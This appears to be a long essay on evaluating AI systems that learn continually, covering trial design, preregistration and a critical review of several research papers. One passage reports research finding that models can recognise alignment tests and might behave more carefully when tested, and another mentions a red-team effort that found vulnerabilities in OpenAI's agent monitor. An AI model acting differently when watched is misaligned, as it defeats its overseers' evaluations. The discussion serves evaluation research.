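The saved state has to be complete, including the context window, the notes, the weights and any stored internal activations. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists these activations as a separate place where experience can persist. A copy that lacks any of these parts may do worse than the original. The copy also needs a duplicate of the database and email system, because if it worked in the real ones, it might leave behind a table or a draft message that the original could find the next morning.

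Outsiders can't do any of this through an ordinary chat window. The developer has to let them save a state, restore it months later and run several copies at once, but it doesn't have to let them read the weights. It can keep the files on its own computers and give the testers a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. If the hash is the same on day 90 as on day 0, nobody has edited the file. The developer could still be running a different file, so it is better if the testers, or a hosting company that both sides trust, restore the saved state.

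### Ninety days with a frozen twin

In a simple schedule, outsiders test the system at the start and again after 30 and 90 days. Before the first test, they write 1,200 questions and divide them at random into three sets of 400, so that the sets differ in difficulty only by chance.

| Day | The learner | The frozen twin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testers save its state and test a copy on set 1 | Still the same system, so it has the same score |
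| 1–29 | Ordinary work in the office | Stays in storage |
| 30 | Testers test a copy on set 2 and repeat the retention battery | Same tests |
| 31–89 | Ordinary work in the office | Stays in storage |
| 90 | Testers test a copy on set 3 and repeat the retention battery | Same tests |

The frozen twin is a copy of the starting system, and testers prevent this copy from learning. It still receives any updates the developer makes to the software both versions share, such as an improvement the developer might make in the second month to the program that turns questions into database queries.

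| | Day 0 | Day 90 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Frozen twin | 50 | 55 | +5 |

The twin has had no experience of the office, so its 5 points come from the update. Subtracting them leaves the part of the learner's rise that the testers can attribute to experience:

$$(62 - 50) - (55 - 50) = 7$$

The two systems were identical on day 0, so their starting scores cancel and the result is the difference between their scores on day 90. With 400 questions, a fifth of them answered correctly by only one system, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 3 to 11 points.

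The subtraction gives the wrong result if the update helps the learner more or less than it helps the twin. An update that improves the search through saved notes doesn't help a twin that has no notes, so the testers would count its benefit to the learner as a gain from experience. They can also credit too little to experience. If the update gives every copy the information that old amounts are in cents, the twin improves but the learner, which already knew this, doesn't.

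Testers can check the assumption by running the learner's day-90 state on the old software, if the two are still compatible.

| | Old software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 50 | 55 |
| 90 days of experience | 54 | 62 |

Experience raises the score by 4 points with the old software and 7 with the new. The extra 3 points require both the experience and the update, so they cannot be attributed to either alone. The developer should publish all four scores.

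If the learner is already 7 points ahead of the twin on the day 30 test and still 7 points ahead on day 90, it has probably kept what it learned in the first month but added little afterwards. That would be better evidence that its learning persists than that it goes on learning.

### Rules fixed before the start

A trial this long produces many results, and a developer could pick the best ones afterwards. Two later test dates, five kinds of question and three ways of scoring give 30 comparisons. If each independently has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

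Advance registration prevents the developer from choosing the main comparison, the threshold or the analysis after seeing the results. Before day 0, the developer and the testers give an outside body a dated document that fixes all three. For the assistant, it might require a lead of at least 5 points over the twin on day 90, with the whole 95% interval above zero, and set the largest acceptable loss on each part of the retention battery. It should also cover accidents, such as the company replacing its database on day 50. Registering every trial also lets outsiders see when a developer has run trials at ten companies and published only the best two.

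One office also provides only one sequence of events, which may have happened to favor the system. Testers could record the 90 days and replay them to fresh copies in different orders, but where staff correct mistakes, the replay soon stops making sense because a copy that makes a different mistake will receive a correction meant for the original. Testers of this kind of work need either several real offices or simulated staff who respond to what each copy does.

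### Keeping the tests private

Published tests lose their value over time. For example, companies compared their models for years on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit that, according to The Decoder, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

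Leaked questions and faulty tests would distort a trial of continual learning more than a trial of a frozen model. A frozen model can only have seen problems that were public before its training ended, but a learner with web access could read a leaked question on day 31 and save the answer. It could also learn from experience what a faulty test accepts, which would raise its score without improving its work. Outsiders should therefore write the questions, have other experts check the answers, and keep both from the developer until the trial is over. Testers shouldn't reuse any question that has passed through the developer's computers, because it may remain in the developer's records.

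A system can recognise that it is being tested even if the test is kept secret. In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026), researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit) had AI agents explore 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. A learner with three months of real office work behind it might notice a fake environment more easily than its twin, and could then be more careful about honesty or refusals than it is during ordinary work. Real questions from staff, taken from weeks when the learner was offline, would be harder to recognise as a test.

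### Logs and a second team

Even a fair test of the scores can't show whether the learner improved without human help. An engineer could read its failures in week three and write it a note about cents and euros, and the learner would then beat the twin because of that note. The developer should therefore log every change to the notes, weights and shared software, with the time, the cause and the name of anyone who took part.

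Notes are fairly easy to log. A log of weight changes would have to include the data used in each update and a copy of the weights after it. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, so 90 nightly copies would need 18 terabytes. An auditor could use the data and the copies to repeat one night's training and see whether it produces the same change.

A second team should then run the registered plan in another office, using its own questions. If the first team misunderstood the database, all its answer keys could share the same error, and more runs by the same people wouldn't reveal it. The second team may also set up the system differently, which can matter a lot, as ARC Prize's two harness scores for GPT-6 Astra showed.

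### When copies go different ways

A trial in one office is still weak evidence about the next one. Copies of a system become different as they learn from different users, so Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluation should track how systems change as they learn instead of relying on one test at release. For example, if three companies run the 90-day trial, their assistants might finish 15 points ahead of the twin, 9 points ahead and 3 points behind. The average gain would be 7 points, but the third company would be better off with the twin.

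Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its capabilities and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as how readily it refuses requests). Ideally, testers would measure both after every change, but they can't when every customer's copy changes all the time. The researchers therefore propose finding out before release how a system could change, then forecasting how each copy will change after release.

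For the first job, evaluators need test environments where many copies go through long series of sessions in parallel. They can write the inputs themselves, including attempts to mislead a copy. They can also simulate users who react to a copy's answers, or let the copy choose its own next task. They periodically pause each copy's learning and test it. For the office assistant, they might simulate 100 offices, some with careful staff and some with staff who praise any quick answer, and count how many assistants become overconfident.

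The records from these runs would then serve as training data for a forecasting monitor. Each example contains a copy's state, the interactions that followed and the behaviour testers measured afterwards. The monitor might estimate that a customer's assistant has a 10% chance of becoming unacceptably overconfident within a month. Its forecasts should be well calibrated, and it should warn when a copy is getting harder to predict or is receiving inputs that look like deliberate manipulation. The developer could then test the riskiest copies first.

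No such monitor exists yet for a deployed system that keeps learning. The nearest example in the paper is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within one context window.

### Can anyone forecast a learner?

Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that forecasting may fail for fundamental reasons. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a tiny initial difference $d_0$ between two states grows roughly as

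$$d(t) \approx d_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. Say that differences between two assistants double every week. A gap of 0.1 points, far too small to measure, becomes 12.8 points in seven weeks. Measuring the start ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only about three weeks.

The other obstacle is that a system may settle into any of several states, and testers may find only some of them. Suppose an assistant saves a wrong note about returns, relies on it, and then saves its own answers as further support, so that each wrong answer makes the next more likely. If no simulated office ever leads to that first note, testers won't see the problem. Even if all 100 simulated offices turn out well, the true share of bad outcomes could be as high as 3%, or 300 of 10,000 customers, and that assumes the simulations resemble real offices.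 Someone trying to corrupt an assistant can also search for the rare events that lead to such a failure.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers can design systems to reduce both problems. They suggest learning rules that bring slightly different states closer together, limits on how much a system learns before its next check, and automatic pauses or rollbacks when forecasts become unreliable. They admit that these measures are all voluntary. They also consider the view that no general-purpose learner can avoid these problems, and reply that only experiments can settle it. That is fair, but it leaves open whether forecasting monitors are useful. Testing copies on fixed dates doesn't depend on forecasts, so it would still work for a chaotic system, although a good result on day 90 would be weak evidence about day 180.

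Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that existing tools are enough. They would keep the filters that check a system's output, which can already block clearly harmful text, but they expect these filters to miss new abilities or catch them too late. They also reject simply borrowing methods from traditional online learning, because those methods require a test after every step. Developers already explore what a model could become by fine-tuning it and attacking it before release. The researchers say this work has a similar aim to theirs but ignores what a particular copy will go through in use.

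### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can get long access to an AI company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Those improvements came from building new models, so they aren't evidence that any one model learns continually.

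The blogger thezvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of what it had access to, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

Anthropic had published an estimate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before, and access to data from unreleased models raised this to 1.9. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup doesn't show how much faster the whole company works.

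Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A second team can't replicate the analysis from the public version.

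METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but companies give it access and free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains. Depending on companies for access gives METR a reason not to offend them, but it has still criticised Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion.

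A 90-day trial of the office assistant would require outsiders to run the system themselves, whereas at Anthropic, METR mostly studied data that the company had already collected. Some of METR's shorter projects are closer to such a trial. METR's *Updates* describe one in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

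### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Most of the cost of a trial is probably labour. If each of the 1,200 questions takes half an hour to write and check, that is 600 hours of work. Running the systems would cost far less. With one test on day 0, two on each later date, and three attempts at every question, they would produce 6,000 answers. Keeping the twin between tests costs almost nothing because it is only a stored file. A large developer could easily afford a trial for one product, but a small company choosing an assistant could not, and would have to rely on someone else's results.

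Privacy is harder to protect, because the learner's saved state contains whatever the office has told it, including salaries and customers' complaints. Testers could remove names from the notes, but that might also remove some of the lessons, and nobody can reliably remove a name from the weights. It would be safer to run the tests on the company's own computers and let the testers take away only the scores. Outside testers can also be attacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

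Trade secrets should be less of an obstacle here than they were at Anthropic. METR was asking what drives the company's progress, so its best evidence was what a competitor would want. The scores of a learner and its twin reveal little about how the learner works, so a developer can publish them in full. The logs are more sensitive because they may describe the training method, but without them nobody can rule out that the learner improved because of notes an engineer wrote. A reasonable compromise is for the developer to show an auditor the complete logs under a confidentiality agreement and publish a list of every human intervention.

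## How far do the strongest recent claims meet these standards?

Few developers would wait for a 90-day trial before announcing a result. In April 2025, the software company Red Hat published an article titled "Sculpting subspaces: How we solved continual learning in LLMs". Researchers have since made several other strong claims, mostly about methods that change a model's weights. Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own experiments.

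### Protecting the old weights

Red Hat's method looks for spare capacity in a network and tries to confine new learning to it. A network stores its weights in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Any matrix W can be split into

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

where V contains input directions, U contains output directions, and Σ shows how strongly the matrix passes each input direction on to its output. The method treats the strongest directions as old knowledge and the weakest as free space. It repeats the split before each new task. It protects more directions in layers that pass their input on almost unchanged, from 10% of them at an importance score of 0 to 80% at a score of 1.

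If ordinary training would change the matrix by G, the method uses this instead:

$$G' = G - U_h U_h^\top G\, V_h V_h^\top$$

where h marks the protected directions. According to the article, this guarantees that every update stays in the unused part of the matrix, but the formula is weaker than that. It only blocks changes that lead from a protected input direction to a protected output direction. A protected input can still have a new effect on an unprotected output, so old behaviour can change. The method also assumes that weak directions don't matter much, which may be wrong for knowledge that the model rarely uses.

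Red Hat tested the method on sequences of 5 and 15 text classification tasks, using the small model T5-large. It then tested the method with Llama 2 7B on TRACE, a benchmark that includes arithmetic, programming and several languages. The table shows average accuracy after the last task.

| Method | 5 tasks | 15 tasks | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one task after another | 28.5% | 7.4% | 23.0% |
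| O-LoRA, the best earlier method | 75.8% | 69.6% | 41.3% |
| Red Hat's method | 75.9% | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Training on all tasks together | – | – | 52.3% |
| A separate model for each task | – | – | 57.6% |

The method forgets far less than ordinary fine-tuning. Its lead over O-LoRA is small on the classification tasks and larger on TRACE, where it still falls 3.9 points short of training on all the tasks together. The article gives no scores for the untrained models, so readers can't calculate how much either one learned.

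The article also reports a backward transfer of +7.1 points on TRACE, meaning that the model improved on earlier tasks as it learned later ones. A method can achieve this by learning each task badly at first. Subtracting the improvement from the final scores implies that the model averaged about 42% across tasks just after learning each one, compared with 57.6% for separate models. But the same calculation gives only about 30% for ordinary fine-tuning, which should learn each new task well, so the published figures may not follow the article's own definition of backward transfer.

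The tests of earlier abilities were broader than usual, covering six general skills. The article reports a "modest drop" in arithmetic and general reasoning. On safety, the retrained model did better than the original in 18% of comparisons and worse in 4%. On following instructions, it did better in 24% and worse in 20%.

According to the article, the method's fixed number of free directions may limit it on long sequences of tasks. Fifteen tasks is a short sequence for an office assistant that retrains every night. People also divided the data into tasks for the method, and the article doesn't report how few examples the method needs. The results support the claim that the method reduces forgetting over a short sequence of tasks, but not the much larger claim that it solves continual learning.

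*Towards Continual Learning* (2026), a rival paper, offers some outside evidence. It tested Sculpting, apparently the method from *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025), the research paper behind the article. With the official settings, Sculpting forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning but more than the rival method. The rival method keeps only the changes that lead from free inputs to free outputs, which closes the gap in the formula above. The rival method's developers had an interest in outperforming Sculpting, but their results still confirmed its main benefit.

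### Changing a few memory slots

Another way to protect old knowledge is to change very few weights at a time. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (October 2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues replaced one layer of a language model with a pool of a million memory slots. Each slot holds trainable numbers, and the model uses only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token.

Some slots help with almost everything, such as grammar, so changing them could do widespread damage. To avoid these, the researchers give each slot i a score:

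$$\text{score}_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c_i$ is how often the model uses the slot on the new material, and $n_i$ is the number of batches of ordinary text, out of |B|, in which the model uses it. With 1,000 ordinary batches, a slot that accounts for 1% of use on the new material but appears in all 1,000 batches scores zero. A slot that accounts for only 0.2% of use but appears in four batches scores about 0.011. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores.

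"Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning" reports an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion weights was taught 1,000 quiz facts, one after another. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate test of general questions, fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a common kind of adapter. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts. The three methods didn't all use the same optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) in this comparison, but the sparse method also forgot less in tests where they did.

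Each fact took one training step, on a batch of 64 versions of the sentence. This uses real experience efficiently, since someone has to supply the fact only once. The facts came from TriviaQA, a public set of quiz questions, so the model may already have known some of them. A second experiment used Wikipedia paragraphs but also tested the model with factual questions, so neither experiment shows whether the method can teach a skill.

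A thousand facts may also be too few to show how well the method would work over years of use. Each step changed 500 slots, so the whole sequence changed at most half the pool. In a longer sequence, later facts would increasingly have to share slots with earlier ones. A test with 100,000 facts would show whether the 11% loss stays small.

The original method needs a model built with memory slots from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pre-trained models and also finds little forgetting, while ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged performance on school mathematics. This supports the main result on other models, but the models were again taught facts for answering questions. The paper also describes a task-dependent trade-off between learning and retention, so choosing slots carefully doesn't remove the conflict between plasticity and stability.

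### A model that writes its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is how a model can learn more from a short text. Its system, SEAL, trains a model to write its own training data.

Given a page about returns, for example, a model might write a list of facts that follow from it. A copy of the model then trains on the list and answers questions about returns without seeing the page. If the copy does well, further training makes the original model more likely to write similar lists. This training happens before the model uses such lists to learn from new material.

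The researchers tested this on short passages from SQuAD, a reading test. For the first column below, the model learned one passage at a time, restarting from the same weights for each. For the second, it learned 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's statements, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
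| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's statements, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The model answered without the passage, so the 14.3-point gain must have come from its weights. Practice accounted for about half of that gain, 7.3 points, but added only 2.8 points with 200 passages.

The practice should count as part of the system's experience. It used two rounds of 50 passages, with five candidate lessons for each passage, so the researchers had to train and test 500 temporary copies of the model. At 30 to 45 seconds per copy, running them one at a time would take about four to six hours. Each practice passage also came with questions and correct answers, which an office could supply for a few documents but probably not for every email.

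SEAL's best-known figure is a 72.5% success rate on ARC puzzles, up from 20% without practice. It comes from five attempts at each of eight puzzles, so SEAL succeeded 29 times out of 40. The researchers had picked puzzles that the small model could solve when people chose the best training settings, and it solved all eight with those settings. SEAL had to find good settings from a fixed set of options, such as whether to rotate the examples and how long to train. The result is interesting, but it is little evidence of how SEAL would do on unfamiliar puzzles in general.

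*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes a related limit of SEAL. A model could in principle improve itself with any program it can write, but in SEAL it chooses only the training data and settings for a procedure that people have fixed.

Zweiger and colleagues also tested one model on a series of passages. As it learned new ones, its scores on earlier ones gradually declined, though they didn't collapse completely. SEAL has no mechanism to prevent forgetting, and the researchers say that it still forgets. The 200-passage result doesn't contradict this, because the model studied those passages together in a single run.

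### Using an example as a teacher

Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) handles forgetting better. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that a model can often do a task well when it has an example in its context window. SDFT uses the model with the example to teach the same model without it.

Suppose an analyst supplies a correct query for a question about old sales. The model first answers the question without seeing the query. The teacher, which can see it, then shows at each token how likely it would have been to write the same thing. Training moves the model towards the teacher by reducing

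$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x,c)\big)$$

Here x is the question, c is the analyst's example and y is the answer. The researchers got better results by comparing the two distributions in the opposite order, as Sieve does. Unlike in Sieve, the learner writes the answers it trains on, so training can correct the learner's own mistakes and is less likely to change how it writes in general.

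On a test of choosing software tools, the original model got 42% right without examples and 100% with them, so it was a good teacher when given examples. This teacher was also closer to the original model's behaviour than a conventionally fine-tuned model was, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

The main experiment trained one model with 7 billion weights on tool use, science questions and medical questions, one after another. With SDFT, the model improved on each new skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training moved to the next. Three skills is a short sequence, but this is the right kind of test, and SEAL did badly on a similar one.

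A second experiment taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, which happened after its pre-training data ended. The original model answered none of the questions correctly, so this test has an unusually clear baseline. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, required the model to use a fact without being pointed to it.

| Method | All details correct | Indirect questions |
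|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further pre-training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

SDFT did much better than ordinary fine-tuning on the indirect questions, which suggests that the model can use the new facts rather than just repeat them. Giving the original model the right article still worked slightly better. But the researchers always supplied the right article, which a real search wouldn't always find, so the comparison doesn't settle whether it is better to store new facts in weights or in notes.

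SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and about four times as long. It also needs a model that can learn well from examples in its context. On science questions, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. Models trained with SDFT sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text" although they had been given no text. The researchers mostly fixed this by ignoring the first few tokens in training.

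The researchers tracked the model's earlier abilities by averaging its scores on six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, programming and following instructions. They write in the abstract that the model accumulates skills "without performance regression", but acknowledge in the discussion that "some degradation of prior capabilities remains". The second statement is safer to rely on. None of the six benchmarks tests whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

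Outside evidence on SDFT is mixed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that a model trained with SDFT kept its skills across three domains but handled changed Wikipedia facts badly. The disaster experiment was easier than the Wikipedia test in one way, because the model had no old answer to replace. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) lists the SDFT paper as published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The paper has therefore passed peer review, but reviewers don't normally repeat the experiments.

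SDFT also depends on expert examples. The office assistant would need someone to write a good answer for each kind of question, but its users mostly leave short complaints. The researchers list learning from noisy examples and user conversations as future work.

### Fast memories, slow memories and sleep

In *Introducing Nested Learning* (7 November 2025), Google researchers Behrouz and Mirrokni propose changing the network's design as well as how it trains. They treat a model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another, with parts that learn at different speeds. In the office, a fast part could follow today's conversation while a slow part gradually absorbed the rules about old amounts.

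The announcement says the aim is to "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. The accompanying paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), is more cautious. It reports that Hope, a network built on these ideas, improves continual learning and the use of long texts, but it also describes forgetting as a natural consequence of limited capacity. If that is right, a network of fixed size cannot avoid forgetting completely, because it has to drop something to make room. A better design could still control what the network forgets, and a fair test would measure that control over long sequences.

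*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) addresses the next step, moving what a model picks up in its context window into its long-term weights. The paper dates from June 2026, though a version had been public since September 2025. Google Research (2026) presented the sleep framework on its blog on 27 October as a new way for language models to retain knowledge.

The method has two phases. In consolidation, the model transfers recent lessons from its context to more stable weights. In dreaming, it writes practice material for itself and trains on it. Separating the two phases is meant to limit forgetting.

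The sleep method's reported scores are slightly higher than SEAL's. On ARC puzzles, it scored 80%, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. If both were tested on SEAL's eight puzzles with five attempts at each, the difference is only 32 successes to 29, which chance could easily produce. On single passages from SQuAD, the sleep method scored 48.9%, compared with 46.7% for SEAL. Both tests measure how well a model learns from a small amount of material, not whether it retains earlier learning through many sleep phases.

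### A model that edits its own weights

The most dramatic claim appears in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026). The paper reports that Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, improved itself without any training.

In each session, the model received its graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics and a Python workspace where it could read and change its weights. The software blocked ordinary training. The model could run itself up to 20 times, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. One kind of edit it used was

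$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, u u^\top W$$

The direction u separates the model's internal activity in finished answers from its activity in unfinished ones. With α = 0.05, the edit removes 5% of what the matrix W contributes in that direction.

In the best-performing version of the experiment, the software also tested each finished edit on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. Eight sessions produced three edits. The researchers tested these edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each.

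| Weights | Accuracy | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.2% | – |
| Edit from session 1 | 57.8% | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| Edit from session 2 | 61.3% | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
| Edit from session 8 | 63.8% | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

The last two gains are too large to be due to chance, and the comparison is careful. Both versions answered the same problems with the same random seeds, and the researchers chose the main test in advance. They reported all eight sessions, including the five that ended without a submission, and mentioned two sessions under an earlier version that also ended without one.

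The abstract adds that the model "keeps getting better" and that its accuracy only rises over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, so later edits replaced earlier ones, and the 6.6 points come from a single edit. The unbroken rise depends on the order in which the three edits arrived. If session 8 had come first, accuracy would have jumped to 63.8% and then fallen. Three different scores in random order have a one in six chance of rising throughout. Fan and colleagues leave further rounds on an already edited model to future work, and those rounds would test whether the gains accumulate.

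The gain also seems to have little to do with learning mathematics. The original model failed to finish 33.6% of its answers within the 16,384-token limit. The best edit changed a timing setting in 48 layers and reduced this to 26.1%. That drop of 7.5 points is large enough to account for the whole gain in accuracy, so the edit seems mainly to have helped the model finish more answers within the limit. This is a useful repair, but a good control would be to give the original model a higher token limit, which might achieve some of the same benefit.

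The edit could have side effects. It corrected 439 wrong answers but also introduced errors in 182 that had been right. According to the model's description of the change, those layers now lose information faster. A test on long documents would therefore be especially useful, but the reported scores for the edits cover only mathematics problems.

In a separate experiment, the researchers overwrote a few rows of weights in a copy of the model with strong noise, which left it unable to solve anything. The undamaged model then did all the reasoning and repaired the copy in a session of edits. Afterward, the copy solved 33.0% of new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The abstract compares this to a broken robot that fixes itself, which could mislead readers about which model made the repair. The undamaged model found the right matrix without being told where to look, which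 is impressive, but this was fault-finding and not learning from experience.

Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The version with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. A company that let its assistant edit itself would need a check like the one in the better experiment and a way to restore the old weights. Fan and colleagues recommend that a person confirm every self-edited model before anyone uses it.

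The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from an automated newsroom, found no independent replication of the work by 26 November. It also describes an earlier experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra edited a small model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly. Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself, which fits the view that these edits are better at removing a fault than at adding knowledge.

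### Products and grades

Companies describe their products in looser terms. Meta claims persistence when it says Muse Wonder carries information across "days, weeks, months", but stored conversations alone could make that true. Evidence of learning would require comparing the system with a reset copy.

The table below grades the claims. "Shown" means the maker's own experiment supports that part within the limits described above, and "partly" means the evidence is incomplete. "Failed" means a test went badly, while "not tested" means the reported experiments don't address the point. "Claimed" marks a statement that needs more evidence before it can be graded. A dash means there is no grade, though someone may have run a test. Persistence here requires only that the improvement survives without the lesson in the context window. Showing that it also survives months of other work would take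 a trial like the 90-day one.

| Claim | Attribution | Efficiency | Generality | Persistence | Retention | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat's method | Partly | Not tested | Partly | Shown | Partly | Partly, by a rival |
| SEAL | Shown | Partly | Partly | Shown for single lessons | Failed | None known |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Shown | Partly | Not tested beyond facts | Shown | Partly | Partly, in a follow-up |
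| Nested Learning | – | – | – | – | Claimed | – |
| Sleep framework | – | – | – | Claimed | Claimed | – |
| SDFT | Shown | Not tested | Partly | Shown | Partly | Mixed |
| Self-edited weights | Shown | Not tested | Not tested beyond mathematics | Shown for single edits | Not tested | None known |
| Muse Wonder | – | – | – | Claimed | – | – |
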